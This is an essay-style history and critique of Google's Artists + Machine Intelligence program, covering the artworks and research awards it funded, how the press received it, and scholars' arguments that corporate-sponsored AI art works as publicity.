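Fefegha, who runs a design studio in London, wanted to train a model on rap and hip hop lyrics by Black artists and have it generate stories, poems or advice. He built the model, trained it on lyrics he had collected himself, and used it to produce poetic answers to everyday questions. He told Google Arts & Culture that the algorithm worked but he lacked the lyrics to train it properly. The full version needed a large public dataset, and Fefegha (2021) says in *Hip Hop Poetry Bot* that no such archive existed, as is the case for much work by Black artists. He launched the project as a proof of concept, with an open call for rappers and poets to contribute their words.

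Lyrics are easy to find online, but Fefegha lacked a collection that anyone could openly train on, and he could not get one in five months with $10,000 and a Google mentor. His solution was to ask the writers, a step Agüera y Arcas left out when he compared neural networks to cameras in his essay. Asking was slow, and the project page lists no finished version.

Syms is an American artist who works in video and performance. As of April 2021, her "Neural Swamp" was a play for five screens in which five characters talked and sang over one another. Machine learning generated two of the voices from recordings of her voice. She explained in Google Arts & Culture's *When your voice is the dataset* that each person's voice is unique, and that the difficulty of copying one had seemed to her important to being human. She copied her own voice for that reason, and also so that nobody else had to give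 up theirs.

The work changed before it reached the United States. When the Philadelphia Museum of Art opened it in May 2022, it had three main characters, Athena, Dee and Jenny, and Athena was a professional golfer. Syms says in *Artist Statement* that their voices came from recordings of three well-known performers. A second network, trained on her writing and on screenplays, generated the script live, so the characters seemed to be reading through a play that was still being written. Syms wrote that the work was made up of the text and speech of Black women, and that the pressure between their labour and the institutions using it was in a way the work itself. She attributed any glitch to the failure of "institutions and systems", not of the art. That rule is convenient for an artist, and it resembles one that American Artist objected to in predictive policing, under which no outcome can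 count against the system.

In 2018, before the AMI Grants existed, the museum had announced that it was commissioning the work with the Fondazione Sandretto Re Rebaudengo in Turin, and the two institutions bought the finished piece. The museum's announcement credits two of its own funds for the exhibition and doesn't mention Google. As with "Archive Dreaming", AMI helped to develop a work that another institution had already decided to commission, so it's hard to say how much of either work would have existed without the program. Google's technical help was probably worth more to both artists than the money.

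### Thirty-seven research awards

Google's *Historical AMI Research Awardees* lists 37 awards from 2017 to 2024. The table counts each project once, even where several people shared it.

| Year | Awards | One of the projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | Golan Levin: hand tracking for a fast finger dance in virtual reality |
| 2018 | 4 | Rebecca Fiebrink and Phoenix Perry: machine learning tools for game developers |
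| 2019 | 4 | Ciira Maina: judging the health of Kenyan ecosystems from birdsong |
| 2020 | 5 | Beth Coleman: an AI system based on the fiction of Octavia Butler |
| 2021 | 5 | Frederic Fol Leymarie: generating calligraphy and graffiti from movements |
| 2022 | 5 | Peter Reiner: interviews with musicians who write songs with AI |
| 2023 | 5 | Vivek Bald and Kat Cizek: what old paper watermarks can teach about trust in AI images |
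| 2024 | 7 | Preeti Mudliar: AI-generated art and traditional artisans in India |

Google's list is probably incomplete. UAL reports that its Creative Computing Institute received several awards and that Memo Akten, then a doctoral student, won one of the first in 2016, but none of these is on the list. However, UAL also calls Fefegha's grant a Research Award, so it may be using the name loosely.

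The seven awards in 2024 were $20,000 each, or $140,000 in total. If all 37 awards over eight years had been that size, they would have totaled $740,000, compared with $60,000 in stipends for the six AMI Grants. These amounts are very small for Google, though useful to a humanities department.

The awards also shifted from making things toward scholarship. All six in 2017 and 2018 went to people building artworks, tools or designs. Most of the twelve in 2023 and 2024 paid for books, articles, courses or studies. Google asked for this work in 2023, when Google Research's *Featured research collaborations* invited proposals from fields such as anthropology, history and linguistics. Scholars may produce better criticism of AI than artists do, but those with unrestricted gifts have no particular reason to talk to engineers.

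Lauren McCarthy's "SOMEONE", from 2018, was one of the early artworks. McCarthy, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined a human version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. She planned to fit homes with cameras and with remotely controlled switches, lights and appliances. Visitors to a command centre would watch the homes and run them in place of a smart speaker. The piece was on show at 205 Hudson Gallery in New York in February and March 2019. People used to a device listening in their kitchen may feel differently when the listener is a stranger in a gallery. Google also sells smart speakers, so AMI was funding criticism of one of the company's own businesses, although the project description mentions only the competitor.

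Tegan Maharaj's "Explorisk" had a more practical aim. Maharaj, at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2021 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Predictive models can estimate how a danger to a whole population translates into danger for one person, and how several dangers interact, but their output is hard for policymakers to use. Maharaj wanted artists and designers to develop a visual language for it, so that people could compare ways of reducing a risk. The proposal left the form open, from short subtitled films to augmented-reality pictures or flow charts. Artists would explain findings that researchers already had, which is a more modest role than the one AMI's leaders described, and maybe a more useful one. The list gives a plan but no result, as it does for most projects.

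In 2024 Jess Herrington and Ben Swift of the Australian National University won an award to study long-term creative relationships with generative AI. They focused on the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Artists + Machine Intelligence Awards* (2024) explains that people generally used these systems in separate sessions, opening an app such as Google's Gemini, typing a prompt, adjusting the result and stopping. Herrington and Swift asked whether the work would improve if the system kept earlier sessions in its context. Of the projects described here, this one came closest to a question Google's product teams would also have been asking.

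### After the residencies

Allado-McDowell was still co-leading AMI when the grant results came out in April 2021. The date they left is unclear. Their biography at the Southbank Centre, which runs up to a solo exhibition in New York in 2025, lists no current post at Google.

Google's count of more than fifty people supported fits the public record reasonably well. The 37 awards, six grants and early collaborations come close to that number, even without counting partners on shared projects. But the count includes scholars as well as artists. In *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) put the number of sponsored artists at about 25. They still in effect describe AMI as the largest such effort by a technology company, since they say Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI each supported only one or a few artists.

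Sanchez and colleagues date AMI's grant and residency to 2016–2020. Those dates are right for the part of the program that put artists in touch with Google staff, as no second round of AMI Grants is known. The Research Awards continued for at least four more years. Google closed applications after the August 2024 round and told applicants to look for news in spring 2025, but there is no sign of a new award since 2024. The newest names on Google Research's *Artists + Machine Intelligence (AMI) Research Awardees* appear to be from that year. As far as outsiders can tell, the program has not formally closed, since AMI's own page invites people to email projects for Google to sponsor.

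Google has continued to commission art. In 2025 it opened Gradient Canvas, an exhibition of 13 new works at its Gradient Canopy office in Mountain View, California. The artists used Google's tools to make work about the ecology of the Bay Area. Some scanned native plants or trained models on satellite images of the region, according to Google Arts & Culture's *11 Artists Inspired by the San Francisco Bay Area*.

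Google presents the Gradient Canvas exhibition as part of a partnership with artists that runs from DeepDream through AMI to the present. Two of the exhibition's artists had earlier ties to AMI. Casey Reas won Research Awards in 2017 and 2018 for an experimental film. Anadol kept working with Google after "Archive Dreaming", and Google's *Powering the world's first AI arts museum* mentions projections of the Los Angeles Philharmonic's archives in 2018 and a piece using data from its quantum computing group in 2020. Gradient Canvas was a different arrangement, though. AMI was supposed to bring artists into research before anyone had settled what a technology was for. For Gradient Canvas, Google commissioned established artists to make work for one of its buildings with tools it had already developed.

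## How artists, the press and critics judged it

Reporters gave the first outside opinions of AMI. The program had barely begun in early 2016, so they could judge only the Gray Area show. Two American reports were curious and friendly. Cade Metz, in a WIRED piece that Gray Area republished, called the evening "uniquely hip yet wonderfully geeky". Alexander Lloyd, a regular patron who had just spent a few thousand dollars on a work, told Metz he had never before seen art that worked "more like a science project". Steven Hansen, a recent intern at DeepMind, was less impressed and compared DeepDream to an advanced version of Photoshop.

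Metz also noticed that Google was inviting visitors to try Cardboard, its virtual reality headset, at the edges of the gallery. Clay Bavor, who ran virtual reality at Google, sponsored the show.

In *Google's Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists*, a short report for Fortune, Brueck (2016) treated the computers as the painters, but added that researchers and artists had fed them the images. The report then turned to DeepMind's Go program and new health project. For Google, this was excellent publicity from an art show, whether or not anyone there planned it.

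A Guardian article syndicated in FAD Magazine was more doubtful. Its writer liked Akten's "GCHQ" but thought plenty of the other works were poor and that most looked like "dorm-room mandalas". The writer asked why Google bothered, since the auction total was tiny beside the roughly $550 billion market value of its parent company, Alphabet. Akten answered, "It's an amazing recruitment campaign, I think". Google could put itself at the centre of a community of artists, hackers and developers, and perhaps hire from it later.

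Akten also defended the work. DeepDream produces patterned noise that resembles something like a sparrow's head just enough for the viewer's brain to fill in the rest, and Akten thought the program therefore mirrored human vision. Dylan Kerr, a New York writer and curator, agreed that the technique was more distinctive than the pictures, but he wanted art that used it to tell stories or convey meanings worth sustained attention.

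Most DeepDream art quickly failed that test. Artnome (2018), a site about digital art, argued that an algorithm's effect becomes kitsch once everyone has the algorithm, but it also gave DeepDream much of the credit for the public's interest in machine learning and art. In *Deep Else*, a survey of AI art, Grba (2022) found that DeepDream works were seldom more than decorative and that the trend soon faded.

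### Anadol's account of what he gained

The warmest judgment of AMI comes from Refik Anadol, its best-known former resident. His museum of AI art, Dataland, opened in downtown Los Angeles in June 2026 (Hertzfeld, 2026, *Inside Refik Anadol's Dataland, the world’s first AI art museum*). A month later, DATALAND (2026) credited AMI with shaping the course of his practice. By its account, artists who wanted to work with machine learning in 2016 had no tools built for art, no peer community and no institution ready to show the results. Anadol was already making public works from data such as wind and temperature. During the residency he began to ask whether a machine that can learn can also dream, and "Archive Dreaming" followed.

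Anadol's account is that of a beneficiary who still works with Google. He is better placed than anyone to know what influenced him, but the story is a little too neat. SALT had already commissioned "Archive Dreaming", so the project didn't simply grow out of questions he asked at Google. He also had peers, as Tyka's list of early DeepDream artists shows. One success among more than fifty recipients is little evidence of what the others gained.

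Dataland has started a residency with Google Arts & Culture, on terms similar to those of the AMI Grants but with more money. It chose four artists from more than five hundred applicants. Each receives $25,000, mentoring from Anadol's studio, and access to Google Cloud and the museum's computers. They can also use the Large Nature Model, which, according to Dataland, was trained only on ecological data that its makers had permission to use.

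Three of the seven jurors work at Google, including Amit Sood, who founded Google Arts & Culture. On 1 December 2026, Sood and Anadol announced the residents' exhibition, "Plus Ultra", in a post on Google's blog, *4 artists debut works from our first Dataland residency* (Anadol and Sood, 2026).

### The charge of publicity

Company sponsorship of this kind is central to the case that Zylinska (2020), in *AI Art*, made against the field. Joanna Zylinska, a media theorist and artist, argues roughly as follows:

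1. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple sponsor much of the artistic research on AI, and this is probably no accident.
2. The resulting works produce endless variations inside a closed system while promising the public something new. She calls this platform art. Nobody can predict the next image, but everyone can be sure it will be as pointless as the last.
3. Colour, speed and sheer quantity of data hold viewers' attention much as Candy Crush does, and leave them stimulated but passive.
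4. Nothing in the work leads viewers to ask who owns the system, who trained it or whom it will be used on.
5. The art therefore serves as "a PR campaign for corporate interests", and arts organisations join in because that is where the funding and excitement are.

By this argument, an artist can be sincerely curious about neural networks and still make an advertisement for them. Zylinska calls Gene Kogan, Tyka, Akten and Klingemann "poster boys for AI art as underwritten by Google". The last three had shown at Gray Area. She doesn't mention AMI in her chapters on generative art, so her target is Google-backed AI art in general.

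She does not object to machines in art. Agüera y Arcas had cited her earlier work with approval, and in *AI Art* she still holds that human art has always been technical. She wants art that examines "who funds, trains and owns our algorithms". Her main example is Trevor Paglen's "It Began as a Military Experiment" (2017), which looks at first like rows of ordinary portraits. Up close, small white symbols are visible over each face. The photographs come from a database that the American military built to develop face recognition. But she finds something "romantically futile" in Paglen's efforts at exposure, because most people already know that technology companies watch them and few stop using their services.

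Zylinska is unfair to at least one of her four artists. She says they seem unwilling to pursue serious political questions, but Akten's text on "GCHQ" had tied the progress of deep learning to mass surveillance. Even if the picture alone conveys none of this, she argues that Paglen's pictures also need the explanation around them and that this is no fault, so Akten deserves the same allowance. Her case might still hold, because if a work that attacks surveillance companies can fetch the top price at Google's own benefit, perhaps the criticism did Google no harm.

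The artist Hito Steyerl took DeepDream's images more seriously. In a passage from *Duty Free Art* (2017) that Zylinska quotes, Steyerl says they reveal "certain presets of machinic vision, its hardwired ideologies and preferences". DeepDream's dogs, which came from its training pictures, are an easy example. Steyerl also asks whose faces such systems treat as signal and whose as disposable noise, and she describes the results as "corporate animism", in which commodities come to life as branded monsters. For Steyerl, then, even a silly DeepDream picture is evidence about the network if someone interprets it. Zylinska criticizes the artists for not doing that interpretation.

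Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, is the critic who names AMI. In *The Shady Light of Art Automation*, Grba (2025) lists it with DeepDream, style transfer apps and the video company Runway as industry attempts to make AI culturally normal. He traces the practice of using art to win acceptance for computers to the late 1950s. He thinks companies gain because artists come to depend on the tools, users test them and supply data, and the public learns to associate AI with a human gift.

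Much of this applies more to a popular app than to AMI, which supported a few dozen people and could not have collected much data from them. The point about feedback does apply, because Allado-McDowell had told Google that artists' feedback was a reason to have them around. Allado-McDowell and Grba agree that the company gets this feedback, but disagree about whether artists should provide it. Grba mentions AMI only in passing and doesn't examine what it funded.

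Grba is much harsher about Anadol. He calls the studio's large installations "virtually devoid of critical views" on surveillance, hidden labour and environmental damage, and thinks their scale and polish hide thin ideas. His examples include "Melting Memories" and "Machine Hallucination" but not "Archive Dreaming". Some reviewers later dismissed Anadol's "Unsupervised", at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, as a lava lamp. AMI did not commission that work, so the reviews are more relevant to Anadol's later career than to the program.

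The label "platform art" fits most of AMI's DeepDream show and partly fits "Archive Dreaming", which produced endless variations but drew them from a Turkish archive. It doesn't fit the work with 51 temple bells or the set of tools for misspelling words. A closer match in 2026 comes from another part of Google. *Experience two artists' perspectives on philosophy, science, and AI* (Salway, 2026) presents works that Xin Liu and Eunjo Lee made with Google tools such as the video generator Veo. Freya Salway, who runs the lab at Google Arts & Culture, also sat on Dataland's jury.

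Zylinska (2024) has since softened a little. In *After AI Art*, she still finds the early works garish and describes them as a clumsy attempt by the industry to disrupt the art world, but she thinks it is time to move on from them and from her own criticism of them. She now sees a field with room for experiment, ethical reflection and political criticism. The artists she mentions include Anna Ridler and Lauren McCarthy, both of whom AMI had funded. Grba praises Ridler for treating AI as a technology open to criticism and as a social and political system.

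### Allado-McDowell's answer

When Vickers asked in 2017 how AMI dealt with the old tension between artists and multinational companies, Allado-McDowell replied that it was difficult, partly because of "the extreme power differential". They looked inside the company for staff who wanted outside criticism and would do better work because of it. Allado-McDowell said that some staff were not interested, but enough were, and AMI could help them join the conversation openly.

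This was candid for someone on Google's payroll, and the approach makes sense for a residency, since an artist will learn little from an engineer who resents the visit. But the imbalance remained. Google still supplied the money and the staff, and criticism reached only the people who had asked for it, though the teams least willing to host an artist may well have needed one most.

Some of the work AMI funded was critical, including McCarthy's "SOMEONE" and Syms's "Neural Swamp", and this is a better reply to the charge of publicity. Zylinska herself groups McCarthy with Paglen as an artist who uses AI in a more conceptual way, so her publicity argument can't cover everything AMI paid for. It can still apply to the program as a whole, because a company that funds its critics looks open-minded, and the critical works may improve its image more than the pretty ones.

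### No known change to a product

The most important disagreement for AMI's original purpose is whether artists' criticism changed anything at Google. No AMI artist's objection is known to have altered a product or a research decision, and Allado-McDowell gave Vickers no example. Google would have had good reason to publicise one, so the absence of examples is some evidence that the criticism had no such effect. It isn't conclusive, because a conversation can change an engineer's mind without leaving a record, and companies rarely explain why they dropped an idea.

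Criticism from outside has a better documented record. Grba describes two cases and presents neither as an AMI project:

- *Gender Shades* (2018), by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's. They used 1,270 images of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems made significantly more errors on women with darker skin. According to Grba, the findings affected American policymakers and the companies themselves.
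- "Training Humans" (2019–2020), an exhibition by Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford, exposed racial bias in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train image networks. Grba credits the exhibition with the removal of 600,000 pictures of people, about 4 percent of the collection.

Paglen's part in the second case supports Allado-McDowell's belief that artists can notice what engineers miss, but gives less support to the idea that they should do so from inside a company. Both projects published their findings, so anyone could check them and the people responsible had to respond. *Gender Shades* also produced error rates, which engineers are used to acting on, whereas Allado-McDowell had hoped for insights that could not come from numbers.

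Artistic quality seems to have mattered little. Grba dismisses "ImageNet Roulette", a related work by Crawford and Paglen, as neither new nor original.

### What sponsored artists felt free to say

No AMI artist is known to have complained of censorship, although critics of corporate patronage usually suspect that it silences artists. The terms gave Google little formal control, especially over the Research Awards. Akten's experience is the best evidence that Google tolerated criticism. He sold a work about surveillance at Google's benefit and told the press that the show was a recruitment campaign, and he apparently also won a Research Award that year.

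Grba thinks the success of uncritical spectacle tempts young artists "to soften their critical edge" for the sake of their careers. This could happen without anyone forbidding criticism, and it would be hard to detect because outsiders can't see the proposals that artists never wrote or that Google turned down.

The targets of the funded works hint that artists may have avoided criticizing Google. "SOMEONE" was modeled on Amazon's Alexa, Goodwin's car exposed patterns in Foursquare's listings, and Syms blamed institutions in general. Akten's "GCHQ" came closest to attacking Google's own business, and he made it in 2015, before AMI went public. But there are innocent explanations for some of these choices, since Alexa, for example, was the obvious model for a piece about voice assistants, and there are too few works to tell whether artists held back.

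### Getting the tools elsewhere

Artists could get the early techniques without AMI. Style transfer came from a university group in Tübingen, and DeepDream's code was public months before the program launched. Tyka, writing for Google, said that programmers quickly rebuilt both in many languages and developed them further. Vice's *artists make deepdream dream deeper with secret deepui tool* describes artists using a separate tool to push DeepDream further. According to Zylinska, Klingemann adapted open-source code for his own work. Kogan ran a free website, Machine Learning for Artists, that taught others to do the same.

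The claim that artists could have managed without Google altogether is harder to support. The company had released the DeepDream code and TensorFlow, one of the main software libraries for building neural networks. But it kept ownership of the first DeepDream images, as Artnome learned when it asked to buy them soon after Mordvintsev rediscovered them.

Large projects such as "Archive Dreaming" were different. Zylinska notes that GANs required more programming knowledge than DeepDream's simple interface. DATALAND similarly says that the computing power and expertise needed to train models are now "simply unavailable to many artists". It has an interest in saying so because it offers both, and its five hundred applicants may have wanted the $25,000 or the exhibition as much as the computers. But the claim is plausible for artists who want to train their own large model rather than prompt someone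 else's.

Google's help had its limits, too, since it did not get Fefegha the lyrics he needed for the Hip Hop Poetry Bot.
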